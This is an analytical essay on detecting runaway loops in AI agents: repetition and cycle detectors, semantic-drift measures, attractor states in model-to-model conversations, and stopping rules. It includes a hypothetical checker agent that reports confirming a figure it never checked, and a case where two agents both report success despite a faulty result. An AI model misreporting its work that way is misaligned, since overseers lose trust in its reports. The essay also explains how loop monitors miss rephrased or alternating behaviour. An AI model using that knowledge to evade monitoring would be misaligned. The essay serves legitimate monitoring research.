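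A single repeat is weak evidence of trouble. Averaged over six models, 59.5% of runs with a repeat failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still completed about half of its runs with a repeat. Under looser definitions, repetition can even be associated with less failure. Near-duplicate calls (the same tool with different arguments, where either the change was small or the result was identical) occurred in 75.7% of Qwen3-8B's tasks with full history, and the odds of failure in those tasks were 0.68 times the odds in the rest. The ratio was 1.62 for exact repeats and 2.00 for repeated calls that returned something new, so a new result does not guarantee progress.

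### A detector, step by step

OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, has a stuck detector that runs by default. It examines the events since the user's last message and looks for five patterns:

- the same action with the same result, at least four times
- the same action followed by an error, at least three times
- three or more messages in a row from the agent, without user input or meaningful progress
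- two action-result pairs that alternate for at least six cycles
- repeated errors caused by a full context window

Suppose an agent keeps listing the contents of one folder. The detector compares the agent's latest actions and results, ignoring identifiers and usage figures. When four action-result pairs in a row match, it marks the conversation as stuck, and the program can halt it or try a correction. The comparison includes the thought the model states with each action, so a new explanation before each call would prevent a match even if the command stayed the same.

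Other detectors use different thresholds. An older copy of the OpenHands code checks for alternation over the last six action-result pairs, or three rounds of A-B instead of six. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection* describes a tool that reacts to three identical calls in a row or to A-B-A-B. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reduces each call's tool name and arguments to a short fingerprint and looks for matches among the last 20 calls, which catches a stuck loop within three repetitions. *CANDID* looks for cycles of two to four actions. These thresholds seem to be rules of thumb. A cycle of five different actions would escape all the alternation and cycle checks, but the fingerprint check should still catch it because each fingerprint would appear four times among the last 20 calls.

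OpenRouter, a service that gives programs access to many companies' models, offers an optional detector that counts streaks of repeated tool calls. A streak grows by one each time the model receives a call's result and then makes the same call again, so five identical calls in a single turn count as one. The developer can set separate streak lengths for recording the repeat, blocking the call, handing the next turn to a stronger model, and stopping the run. Calls to other tools do not reset a tool's streak, but changing its inputs does. An agent that keeps alternating between opening the same two files would therefore never build up a streak, although a check for alternation would catch it.

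OpenRouter warns that a model can retry a blocked call forever if the developer sets no threshold for stopping. Chen and colleagues refused every repeated call and returned the earlier result with a warning, yet Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block. The share of runs with a loop was 5.7% counting only the calls that ran, and 46.7% counting refused calls as well. A criterion based on repetition therefore has to specify whether it includes refused calls.

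Telling the model about the loop has had mixed results. In *RADAgent* (2026), which automates the analysis of genetic data, the model tended to repeat a tool call instead of stopping when it had finished. A message that forced it to write a summary ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. Chen and colleagues also tried a reminder, but it hardly changed the average number of steps per task (14.85 against 15.00). Perhaps such messages work mainly when the task is already finished.

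### Reworded messages

Exact matching cannot catch the invented stuck conversation, because the analyst and the checker word every request differently. The longest streak is 1, which gives a robustness of −3. The healthy conversation also scores −3, so the score would not help a tester's search distinguish the two.

Even word-for-word repetition could escape. OpenHands' detector considers only what happened after the last user message. If the program that connects two agents passes each agent's text to the other as a user message, this history starts again on every turn and never holds more than one reply. (The older code has a mode for unattended runs that examines the whole history, which avoids the problem.)

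A repetition detector would probably also have missed the accounting agent that spent $50,000 in an hour, because the arguments in its calls must have changed with each correction it tried. OpenRouter lists changing inputs and rephrased text among the things its detector misses. Developers can handle changing inputs by choosing which fields of a call have to match and leaving out, say, a timestamp. This does not help with rephrased text, because a request in ordinary language has no separate field for its meaning.

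Comparing words may be misleading here. One common measure divides the number of distinct words that two messages share by the number that appear in either. Two of the analyst's requests, shortened to one sentence each, are: "Please confirm the March figure before I include it" and "Before the report goes out, could you verify the number for March?" They share 3 of 17 words, a score of 0.18. In the healthy conversation, one message might read "I have confirmed the March figure against the ledger", and another might be the same except for April instead of March. These share 7 of 9 words, a score of 0.78. An alarm for high word overlap would flag the healthy pair and miss the stuck one.

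### Combining call order and meaning

In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues at IBM (2025) tested whether a detector could do better by looking at both the order of an agent's calls and the meaning of the results. They built a stock-market application in which a supervisor agent directs a search agent and a stock-data agent. They ran 525 questions with each of three sets of instructions (poor, good and strict), which gave 1,575 traces.

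To label the traces, they first looked for errors, and called a run that had hit the framework's step limit an "error cycle". They then searched the error-free runs by hand for redundant steps. If an agent kept regenerating information it already had, with identical outputs, they labelled the run a "silent cycle". These two groups made up the 57 bad cycles. Runs that only had some unnecessary steps counted as healthy. The labels are imperfect because a step limit also stops runs that are merely long, and requiring identical outputs leaves out cycles in which the wording changes. The stuck conversation would have counted as bad only if it had hit the limit.

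George and colleagues' call-stack analysis puts a trace's operations in time order and counts how often each sequence of three or more operations occurs. It flags the trace if any sequence's count is at least half a standard deviation above the mean. The semantic method compares the embeddings of outputs with the same parent operation and flags the trace if any two have a similarity above 0.85. The combined method starts with the call-stack analysis and keeps a flag only if some outputs also have a similarity above 0.83. A simpler structural method counts how often one operation leads directly to another.

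The F1 score summarises precision P (the share of flagged traces that are bad) and recall R (the share of bad traces that the method flags) as 2PR / (P + R). The false alarms for the combined method follow from its precision and recall:

| Method | Bad cycles caught, out of 57 | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of direct links | 25 | 525 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
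| Call-stack analysis | 50 | 114 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Similarity of meaning | 52 | 267 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Call stack, then meaning | 49 | about 30 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

The study's abstract compares the combined method's score of 0.72 with 0.08 for structure alone, but 0.08 is the score for link counts. The combined method uses call-stack analysis, which scored 0.45 by itself. Adding the check on meaning was still a large improvement, since it removed about 84 of the 114 false alarms while missing one more bad cycle.

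Checking call order alone gives false alarms because it ignores arguments and results. An agent that looks up the share prices of five companies may repeat the same sequence of operations five times and get new information each time. False alarms from comparing meaning come mainly from the stock data, where long tables of daily prices for two companies had very similar embeddings even when the prices differed substantially. Many healthy runs trigger only one of the two checks, so requiring both removes most of the false alarms. A question that compares several companies could still trigger both.

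The link counts also miss a loop in which two agents do nothing except call each other. The check flags a link only if its count exceeds the trace's own average by 1.4 standard deviations. A trace of this loop has only two kinds of link, and with two counts, neither can be more than one standard deviation above the average, however long the loop runs.

The reported scores are also somewhat optimistic, because George and colleagues chose the best thresholds on the same traces they used for evaluation. Bad cycles made up 3.6% of those traces, and precision would be lower in a service where such cycles are rarer.

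### Cycles of period two

An agent loop can return to an earlier text without reproducing it exactly. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had several models, mostly from 2024, paraphrase a text, then repeatedly paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. Each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. In a sentence about the filibuster, GPT-4o-mini used "safeguard" and "dominating" in round 7, "protection" and "overpowering" in round 8, and "safeguard" and "dominating" again in round 9.

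Wang and colleagues measured this with a normalised edit distance d, based on the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. It is 0 for identical texts and at most 1. If T(i) is the text after round i, their periodicity score is

τ = 1 − average of d(T(i), T(i−2)),

taken over rounds 3 to 15. On English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama3-70B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

A high τ does not establish oscillation by itself, because a text that has stopped changing scores a perfect 1. An oscillation criterion also has to require that consecutive versions differ, for example:

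always, from round 3 on, d(T(i), T(i−2)) ≤ 0.4 and d(T(i), T(i−1)) ≥ 0.6.

With a prompt that required more varied grammar, versions two rounds apart differed by 0.33 on average, while a direct paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68. A run with these values in every round would meet the criterion with a robustness of 0.07, while a text that never changed would fail it with a robustness of −0.6. Unlike the earlier criterion on document length, this one would distinguish between different drafts with the same number of words.

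The explanation that Wang and colleagues offer is that paraphrasing is invertible: if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is also a good paraphrase of B. The models also favoured certain wordings. As the rounds went on, each version became easier to predict from the one before it, and the earlier version became easier to predict from the later one. The same pattern appeared in other invertible tasks, with scores from 0.65 for changing the style between informal and formal to 0.87 for translating back and forth. (Translation alternates between languages by design, so the finding there is that the text returns to nearly the same wording.)

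The cycle persisted when the researchers switched at random between four prompts, and when they alternated between four models. Two agents built on different models could therefore also fall into a cycle. When each new version also had to differ from the one two rounds earlier, the cycle became three rounds long. The criterion above would miss that cycle, so a detector needs to compare each text with earlier ones at several different intervals.

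These results may not apply to the stuck conversation. The paraphrasing models usually received only the latest text, whereas the analyst and the checker receive the whole conversation and do not have to preserve the wording or meaning of the last message.

### Periodic text within one response

A model can also get stuck within a single response. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied this in Google's Gemma 4 models, which had trouble with long lists. Once, when asked to list the 88 constellations, a model began well but ended up giving Volans for 41 of the entries.

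Their detector makes two checks. The first looks for a block of 5 to 40 tokens that occurs at least three times in a row at the end of the text. For a 12-token block, it compares the last 12 tokens with the 12 before them and the 12 before those. The second looks for at least four consecutive lines that are identical apart from list markers, capitalization and extra spaces. Catching the constellation list requires the second check because its entry numbers keep changing.

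Human reviewers then judged 81 outputs without seeing the detector's results. The detector had caught 36 of the 44 outputs they considered repetitive (a recall of 0.818) and raised 5 false alarms (a precision of 0.878). All eight misses contained long repeated blocks that either exceeded 40 tokens or varied between repetitions. The invented agents' 200-token messages would be too long for this detector to catch even if they repeated word for word.

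Lazaridis and colleagues also ran a detector from Antidoom, Liquid AI's method for training models not to loop. It flagged 27 of the 81 outputs, while their own detector flagged 41. On outputs from a Qwen model for 400 other prompts, Antidoom's detector flagged 181 and theirs flagged 74. Nobody labelled the second set by hand, so it is unclear which count is more accurate. So counts based on two reasonable definitions of repeated text can differ by more than a factor of two, and neither definition is consistently stricter.

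Both definitions also miss what Lazaridis and colleagues call "doom looping". With a larger token budget, the two biggest Gemma models often kept revising the same uncertain fact, such as an episode title, in new words until the budget ran out. Removing exact repetition does not necessarily fix this. After Antidoom's training, neither detector flagged any of the Qwen model's 400 outputs, but 113 of the 181 prompts that Antidoom's detector had flagged before training still led to outputs that reached the token limit.

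Training against a repetition score can also produce an agent that barely acts. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action that had broken a loop over the repeated one. In the version they selected, looping fell from 57.3% of runs to 6.1%, and the success rate stayed about the same. A higher learning rate cut looping to 0.7% of runs, but the agent then took only 1.6 steps per task on average, and its success rate fell from 25.1% to 19.3%.

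### Harmless repetition

Agents often have good reasons to repeat a call. In Chen and colleagues' runs with summarised history, 35.5% of Qwen3-8B's steps repeated an earlier call, and three in ten of those returned something new. Whether a detector should compare results as well as calls depends on the task:

| Behaviour | Same call repeats | Same call and result repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Reading pages 1, 2, 3 and so on | No | No |
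| Asking for the "next" page | Yes | No |
| Rerunning tests after each edit, with the same failures | Yes | Yes, if the output is identical |
| Polling a job that is still running | Yes | Yes |
| Trying one correction after another | No | No |
| The stuck conversation | No | No |

A detector that compares only calls could interrupt an agent halfway through a set of search results. Checks for near-repetition have similar problems. *CANDID*'s check for cycles reduces some actions to their type alone, so an agent that scrolls down a long page may appear to be in a cycle. Harmless text can also look periodic. In *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes asking for an internet address in binary. The answer correctly contained a long run of zeros, and the editor cut it off as a loop.

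Rerunning tests shows how much the exact rule matters. Suppose an agent alternates between editing a file and running the tests, and the same three tests fail every time. OpenRouter's streak for the test command keeps growing, because calls to the editing tool do not reset it. OpenHands' detector finds no pattern, because each edit is different. Chen and colleagues' definition counts every test run after the first as a repeat if the output is identical, but many testing tools print how long the tests took, which makes each output unique. None of these rules distinguishes an agent that is slowly narrowing down the fault from one that is guessing.

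Polling is even harder to handle. An agent that checks a 20-minute job once a minute may see the word "running" about 20 times, and OpenHands' documented rule would flag it at the fourth. When the older OpenHands code compares shell results, it looks only at the command and exit code, so it could flag the agent even if the output showed the job advancing from 40% to 60%. OpenRouter lets developers exempt the status tool from detection, but then a real loop that uses that tool can go undetected.

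*Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes such a loop. A coding agent started a command in the background and polled its status, which stayed "RUNNING" after the command finished. The agent kept polling until the user cancelled it. Until the command finished, the agent's calls and results could have been identical to those of a healthy agent waiting for a slow job. The user knew something was wrong only because the terminal showed the finished output.

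## Semantic drift

A stuck conversation can repeat the same meaning in different words, so comparing the words misses the repetition. A program can use embeddings to compare meanings instead, and could also use them to detect a conversation that drifts from its task without repeating itself.

### Measuring a change in meaning

An encoder is a model that reads a text and returns its embedding, often a few hundred numbers long. The usual way to compare two embeddings a and b is to take the cosine of the angle between them:

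cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The product a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position in a and b, and |a| is the length of a. The cosine is 1 for embeddings that point the same way, 0 for embeddings at right angles and −1 for embeddings that point in opposite directions. For example, the two-number embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

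Let e(t) be the embedding of the text at step t, and let s be the similarity of two embeddings, such as their cosine. Then

local drift = 1 − s(e(t), e(t−1))

global drift = 1 − s(e(t), e(0))

Global drift can become large even when local drift is small at every step. Suppose each embedding is at an angle of 10° to the one before, so local drift is 0.015 at every step. If all the steps go in the same direction, the embedding after nine steps is at right angles to the first, and global drift is 1. If each step goes in a random direction, the cosine with the first embedding shrinks on average by a factor of 0.985 per step, and global drift after nine steps averages only 0.13.

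Dispersion describes how widely a group of texts is spread. The group's centre c is the sum of its embeddings, rescaled to length 1. The dispersion is the largest value of 1 − s(e, c) over all embeddings e in the group.

### Settling and wandering

Tacheny uses these measures to sort loops into three regimes. A contractive loop settles in one cluster, an oscillatory loop keeps moving between several, and an exploratory loop wanders without settling. A cluster is a stretch of consecutive steps in which each text has a similarity of at least 0.8 to the one before and the dispersion stays below a limit. The definition allows up to two violations in a row. Raw cosine similarities bunch together at high values even for unrelated texts, so Tacheny corrects them with a curve fitted to people's ratings of sentence pairs.

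He ran two loops of 50 steps with the same 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Both started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations", and at each step the model received only the latest sentence. In one loop, he instructed the model to make the sentence slightly more fluent while preserving its meaning exactly. In the other, he instructed it to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea in an abstract way.

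| Measure | Rewriting | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous sentence | 0.82–0.95 | Mostly 0.2–0.6 |
| Similarity to the first sentence | Levels off near 0.75 | Mostly below 0.2 |
| Clusters found | 5, 2 or 1, with dispersion limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | None |

The rewriting loop settled, although it did not quite preserve the meaning. By step 50, "generations" had become "time zones".

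Tacheny also reports that the dispersion of the rewriting loop's clusters fell over time. With a limit of 0.2, it did fall, from 0.177 in the first cluster to 0.150 in the second. With a limit of 0.1, the last two clusters (0.097 and 0.080) are more dispersed than the first three (0.065, 0.040 and 0.040). The last two are also longer, and a maximum tends to rise with the number of values, so a fair comparison would need windows of equal length.

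The negation loop's sentences, which he prints in full, look very much like an oscillation, although he classes the loop as exploratory and reports that neither loop oscillated. The sentence at step 35 is "Reality is an objective, unchanging truth that exists independently of human perception", while the sentences at steps 34 and 36 describe reality as subjective. The last four sentences describe the world as ordered, chaotic, ordered and chaotic. The sentence at step 35 also nearly repeats the one at step 14, which hardly fits a loop that keeps producing new content.

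Tacheny's method cannot detect a loop that alternates between opposites, because each sentence differs too much from the one before for either side to form a cluster. A better test would also compare each sentence with the one two steps back, as Wang and colleagues did for paraphrase cycles. Tacheny reports no two-step similarities, so it is unclear how well the embeddings would show the alternation.

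From step 3 to step 13, the rewriting loop alternates between two phrases: music "bridges cultural divides" at odd steps and "transcends cultural boundaries" at even steps. The wording therefore oscillates even though the meaning settles.

These are single runs of one small model, measured with one encoder, and they say little about how common each regime is.

### Divergence on a sphere

Tacheny defines an exploratory loop as one that shows "unbounded or aperiodic movement". Movement among these embeddings cannot be unbounded, because they all lie on a sphere of radius 1, where no two points are more than 2 apart. "Unbounded" can only mean that the run fails to settle. An endless run would have to come back arbitrarily close to some earlier point, although with hundreds of dimensions this could take far longer than anyone would let a loop run.

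Drift is bounded, so it can't keep growing for long. If global drift starts at 0.05 and unrelated texts have a drift of about 1, it can meet the earlier growth criterion for at most eight windows in a row. Sudden changes bring it near its limit even sooner. The negation loop had left the subject of music by step 3, and after that its global drift could hardly rise any further, whatever the sentences were about.

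The growth rate of drift also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If d is one minus the cosine, the straight-line distance between two points on the sphere is √(2d). When d doubles within a window, g is 1, but the straight-line distance grows only by a factor of 1.41, so its g is 0.5. A run could therefore meet a growth criterion easily on one scale and barely on the other. Tacheny's correction for human ratings would change g again. He points out that the correction preserves the order of similarities, which is enough for a criterion that compares drift with a fixed threshold, if one also converts the threshold, but not for a criterion based on ratios.

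Path length, here the sum of the local drifts, does not have the upper limit. Tacheny's averages imply a path of less than 7.5 for the rewriting loop over its 50 steps and more than 25 for the negation loop. But swapping synonyms also lengthens the path, so this measure again needs a fixed window and a random baseline.

### Words and meanings in model debates

In their 20-turn debates between models, Ko and Geiping measured wording and meaning side by side. For wording, they used the entropy of each reply's vocabulary,

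H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w),

where p(w) is the share of the reply's words that are the word w. A reply of 100 different words has an entropy of 6.6 bits. If it used 50 words twice each, the entropy would be 5.6 bits. They also used ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Entropy fell steadily over the debates, and the overlap between consecutive turns generally rose. Overlap levelled off at roughly 0.67–0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, and rose from about 0.13 to about 0.2 for Grok and Claude. Judged by wording, the first group was clearly becoming repetitive.

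Semantic similarity between embeddings, by contrast, stayed flat and in several cases fell, while the debates kept moving further from their opening topic. A criterion based on rising word overlap would flag many of these conversations, but one based on falling local drift would not. A criterion based on global drift might flag them for the opposite reason, that they had strayed from the subject.

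Both kinds of measurement can be right, because two replies can share their compliments, transitions and closing questions while making different points. In a debate about banning phones, for example, Claude Haiku repeatedly shifted from the topic to the conversation itself, asking whether the two agents had tested their agreement or were only reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as an insight and began doing the same. The topic had changed, but the new exchanges could still follow the old pattern of praise and elaboration.

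Neither measure reliably indicates trouble, because vocabulary entropy also falls when replies get shorter, and semantic similarity also falls when a conversation moves to its next useful point. Someone writing a criterion has to decide in advance whether repeated phrasing matters if the content keeps changing. It probably matters for two agents writing advertising slogans but not for two agents checking invoices.

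Different summaries of the same embeddings can also give conflicting results. Ko and Geiping measured how widely each model's replies were spread across the 20 topics at the first and last turns, after subtracting each topic's average. In the full 384-dimensional embeddings, the spread shrank for three of eight models and grew for five. When they reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, as one would for a plot, it grew for all eight. An operator who judged settling from a two-dimensional plot would have been wrong about the three models whose spread shrank.

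The broad pattern held with a second encoder, though some individual results changed noticeably. With the first encoder, the final replies of Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash were about 1% further apart when the two models debated each other than when each debated itself. With the second, they were about 13% further apart.

### The "spiritual bliss" state

A conversation can drift a long way without unusual activity. For its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then moved to profuse gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or messages made of blank space. Anthropic called this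 the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had emerged without intentional training. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations in a sample, an average of 96 times in each.

Message counts would not have revealed the drift, because every conversation had 30 turns and each message got one reply. Late messages often shrank to a few symbols, so a token counter might have shown a conversation winding down. There were exceptions, including a transcript that contains one spiral emoji 2,725 times. A repetition detector could have caught the exchanges of identical symbols, but only after the drift was complete.

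The model also entered this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests that gave it specific tasks or roles. One test began with a plan involving darknet nodes and cryptocurrency mixing and ended in lines such as "The gateless gate stands open". Measuring global drift from the task description would probably have detected the change in that run, although Anthropic's evidence consists of transcripts and word and emoji counts, not embeddings.

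When Anthropic let the two copies end an open-ended conversation, they did so after about seven turns on average, before they reached the spiritual stage. The drift therefore resulted partly from having no way to stop.

Alexander's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) proposes that the loop amplifies a bias too small to notice in a single output, because each model returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's tendencies. For example, if each reply strengthened a tendency by 10%, the tendency would be about 17 times as strong after 30 replies, though nobody has measured the actual rate. This suggests that an operator who looked only at local drift could miss the process at every step.

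Later models drifted toward different behaviors. In its 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic repeated the experiment with 200 conversations for each of several models. The bliss state appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended up exchanging single emoji in 66% and 57% of their conversations, respectively. Mythos Preview remained coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended in circular discussion about being unable to conclude.

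An alarm designed around the 2025 pattern would soon have become useless. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, while Opus 4.5 averaged 0.2 and Mythos Preview 37. A check for exact repetition would also miss a circular discussion in fresh and sensible sentences. Such a discussion closely resembles the stuck conversation, except that the agents are trying to say goodbye instead of confirming a figure.

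The clearest case outside the laboratory comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment in which agents ran a small shop in the company's offices. Anthropic added a chief-executive agent, Seymour Cash, to put pressure on the shopkeeper agent, Claudius. Some mornings, staff found that the two had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, the agents reported that it had lasted 12 hours and 47 minutes. The messages still mentioned revenue figures and a sales pipeline, so their embeddings may have stayed closer to those of ordinary business messages than a human reader would expect. More aggressive prompting eventually solved the problem.

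### When settling is a fault

In a rewriting loop, low drift near the end is a good sign, because a finished sentence needs no more changes. In the stuck conversation, low drift is a symptom of the fault. A criterion for settling might be:

always, over the last ten steps, local drift ≤ 0.2.

In Tacheny's rewriting loop, similarity to the previous sentence never fell below 0.82, so the loop meets this criterion with a robustness of about 0.02 or more. The stuck conversation would probably meet it too, since every message is a request to confirm the same figure. A tester using the formula to search for stuck exchanges would find finished documents, and an operator using it to detect completion would mark the stuck conversation as done.

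Reversing the inequality to flag high drift does not help. High drift is a fault when shop agents start discussing transcendence, but drift is also high in a good brainstorming session that moves from one idea to another. Global drift has the same problem, because an agent that starts from a bug report and finishes by writing release notes has moved far from its first text by doing its job.

| Run | Local drift near the end | Global drift | Result |
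|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a sentence | Low | Levels off | Finished |
| Stuck conversation | Probably low | Probably levels off | Runaway |
| Goodbyes that never end | Probably low | Probably high | Runaway |
| From bug report to release notes | Varies | Probably high | Success |

Setting both an upper and a lower limit on drift would not solve this either, because the first two runs would fall in the same part of the range. The healthy conversation may fall there too. If its 100 open items are all monthly figures, the embeddings of its messages may be as similar to each other as those of the share-price tables that George and colleagues compared.

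The Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes a stuck exchange that looks like revision. Two copies of GPT-5.2, told to talk about anything, worked on a template called a "Growth Contract". They praised each other's edits and moved from version 3 to version 3.1. To go further, each asked the other for a function, a domain and a constraint, but neither could supply them. A reader who saw only the edits would think the document was nearly finished.

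In Ko and Geiping's debates, the average score for agreement, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.28 in the early turns to 0.69 in the late ones, while the share of rebuttal fell from 0.157 to 0.061. This would be a good result for agents negotiating a contract but a poor one for agents meant to find flaws in each other's arguments, particularly if they agreed out of politeness.

### Stopping when the meaning stops changing

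In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) tested whether settling is a useful signal for stopping a revision loop. A writer agent drafts an answer to a question, a critic comments and the writer revises, for at most six rounds. The questions come from the HotpotQA benchmark and require facts from several documents. In the simplest version, the loop stops when local drift stays below 0.06 for two revisions in a row. The full policy can also stop the loop when the critic approves the draft or when the quality score that a language model gives each draft stops rising.

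For the question of whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, the first four drafts were 16, 82, 110 and 162 words long, and the local drifts between them were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007. The robustness of "drift stays below 0.06 for two revisions" was 0.06 − 0.144 = −0.084 after the third draft and 0.06 − 0.027 = 0.033 after the fourth, so the loop stopped there. By then the answer was ten times its original length. Local drift is therefore a poor detector of padding, since the last revision added 52 words but hardly moved the answer's embedding.

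An earlier version of the project claimed to prove that such loops converge because each round is a Banach contraction, a step that shrinks the distance between any two starting points by at least a fixed proportion. Repeating a contraction leads to the same final point from every start. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has shown that language models shrink distances this way, and because the same input can produce different outputs. The remaining proof is that the loop ends within the maximum number of rounds, which follows directly from the cap.

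The data are also evidence against a contraction. If every round were a contraction, the drift between successive drafts would fall at every step. It does in the cypress example, first to about a fifth of its previous value and then to about a quarter. Across the 60 test questions, drift fell on average, but it fell at every step in only about 5% of the runs.

Shrivastava generated six drafts for each question and applied every stopping rule to the same drafts, so differences in their results could not come from sampling. Always running six rounds averaged 11,070 tokens per question and produced a quality score of 0.670.

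| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Local drift below 0.06 twice | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Full policy with a judge | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best draft, chosen with hindsight | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

The drift rule saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but a plain counter set to three rounds saved more and did just as well. One reason may be that 80% of measured drifts were below 0.06, so the rule often didn't have to wait long for drift to fall. The rule also needs two revisions before it can act, so it cannot stop before the third draft. On these questions, it behaved much like a counter set to about four rounds.

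The full policy stopped earlier than the drift rule but used 2.3 times as many tokens as running all six rounds, because the judge had to read every draft. The extra tokens did not improve quality. A rule that relied on critic approval alone did not help either, because it ran all six rounds.

Keeping the first draft had the highest average score of any practical rule, although its lead over keeping the sixth was small enough to be chance. HotpotQA answers are short and one draft is often enough, so revision might matter more for a long report. The same small model (8 billion parameters) served as writer, critic and judge, so the quality scores are a rather weak measure.

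Under Shrivastava's rule, the program sets a message's drift to 1.0 if the message has no usable embedding, so that the error cannot stop a run too early. If an encoder returned all zeros for blank text, two agents exchanging blank messages, as copies of Claude Opus 4 sometimes did, would seem to change the subject completely at every turn.

Choosing the best draft with hindsight raised the score to 0.785. Part of this gain is probably not real, because picking the highest of six noisy scores favours drafts that the judge happened to overrate. The drift rule has no information about quality, so it cannot capture whatever gain is real. In the cypress example, it stopped at a draft that scored 0.62, although a later draft with almost the same meaning scored 0.66.

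## Runaway loops made of well-formed actions

No change of threshold would have let the drift rule favour better drafts, and token counts, spending and message rates have a similar problem with the stuck conversation. Three premises explain why:

- Each action in the run passes every check that looks at it alone.
- The harm comes from the sequence of actions.
- If a runaway run and a healthy run produce the same series of a variable, no criterion on that variable can separate them.

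An alarm for this kind of loop therefore needs a variable that depends on the sequence and differs between the two runs.

### Harm without a faulty action

A well-formed action is a single message or call that passes every check applied to it alone. A program might check that a message has a valid recipient, stays under a length limit and concerns the report. "Please confirm the March figure before I include it" passes all three. A stricter check that blocked this request would also block it in a healthy conversation, where it is sensible. No single message causes the loop, since the stuck pair sends 10,080 messages in a week and deleting any one of them would still leave the figure unconfirmed.

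*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a case on a live group of servers in which harm came purely from the order of events. One agent had to find every service running a faulty version of its software and restore the correct version. Another had to set up a trial copy of one of those services, using whatever version the service was running. After the repair agent listed the services, the copying agent read the faulty version and used it to build the copy. Two seconds later, the repair agent fixed the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the correct version.

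### Identical series

A criterion takes a series of readings x(1), x(2), …, x(T) and returns a verdict or a robustness value. If two runs have the same reading at every step, the criterion must return the same output for both. This applies to a threshold, any formula in signal temporal logic, and a neural network trained on the series.

The stuck conversation and its healthy twin meet this condition for their first 100 messages, as these totals show (with costs at the prices used earlier):

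| After message | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost | Messages a minute | Open items, stuck | Open items, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 200 | $0.004 | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| 50 | 50 | 255,000 | 10,000 | $0.92 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,010,000 | 20,000 | $3.33 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The counts differ from message 101 onward, because the healthy agents have stopped. An operator who knew that the job had 100 items could set the limit at 101 messages. But a healthy job with 1,000 items has the same message count as the stuck conversation for 1,000 messages, and for any fixed limit, some healthy job will exceed it. The missing variable is the number of items, which the operator needs to know to choose the right limit.

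Sampling makes real runs vary, so their series will rarely match exactly, and the argument then applies to the probability of each series. If healthy and runaway runs produce each possible series equally often, any criterion flags the same share of both. If the probabilities differ, the gap between the two shares is at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between healthy and runaway runs in the probability of producing a series from any given set. With a distance of 0.1, a criterion that flags 60% of runaway runs also flags at least 50% of healthy ones.

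### More variables, or the words themselves

No combination of calls, tokens, cost and message rate can separate the two conversations, because all four follow from the times and lengths of the messages, which are the same in both. The number of open items separates them on its own.

The transcripts do differ, and anyone who read them would see at once which conversation was stuck. The argument therefore does not rule out variables computed from the words. The number of open items could be one, if a program can extract it from the messages. But most measures of text discard this information. Word overlap and drift both depend on the words, yet neither shows whether anyone has confirmed the figure.

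Sometimes even the full transcript is not enough to tell whether an agent did what it reported. Suppose the checker writes "I have confirmed the March figure against the ledger" in two runs, but it opened the ledger in only one. If the log contains only messages, the transcripts are identical, and neither a person nor a model could tell from them which claim was true. They could find out from the ledger's access log.

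### Livelock

The stuck conversation is a livelock, a problem computer scientists have long dealt with in programs that run side by side. In a livelock, processes stay active and keep reacting to one another without getting anywhere, like two people in a corridor who repeatedly step aside in the same direction. In a deadlock, each process waits for another and nothing happens. A message rate would reveal a deadlock, because activity falls to zero, but the rate can look normal in a livelock.

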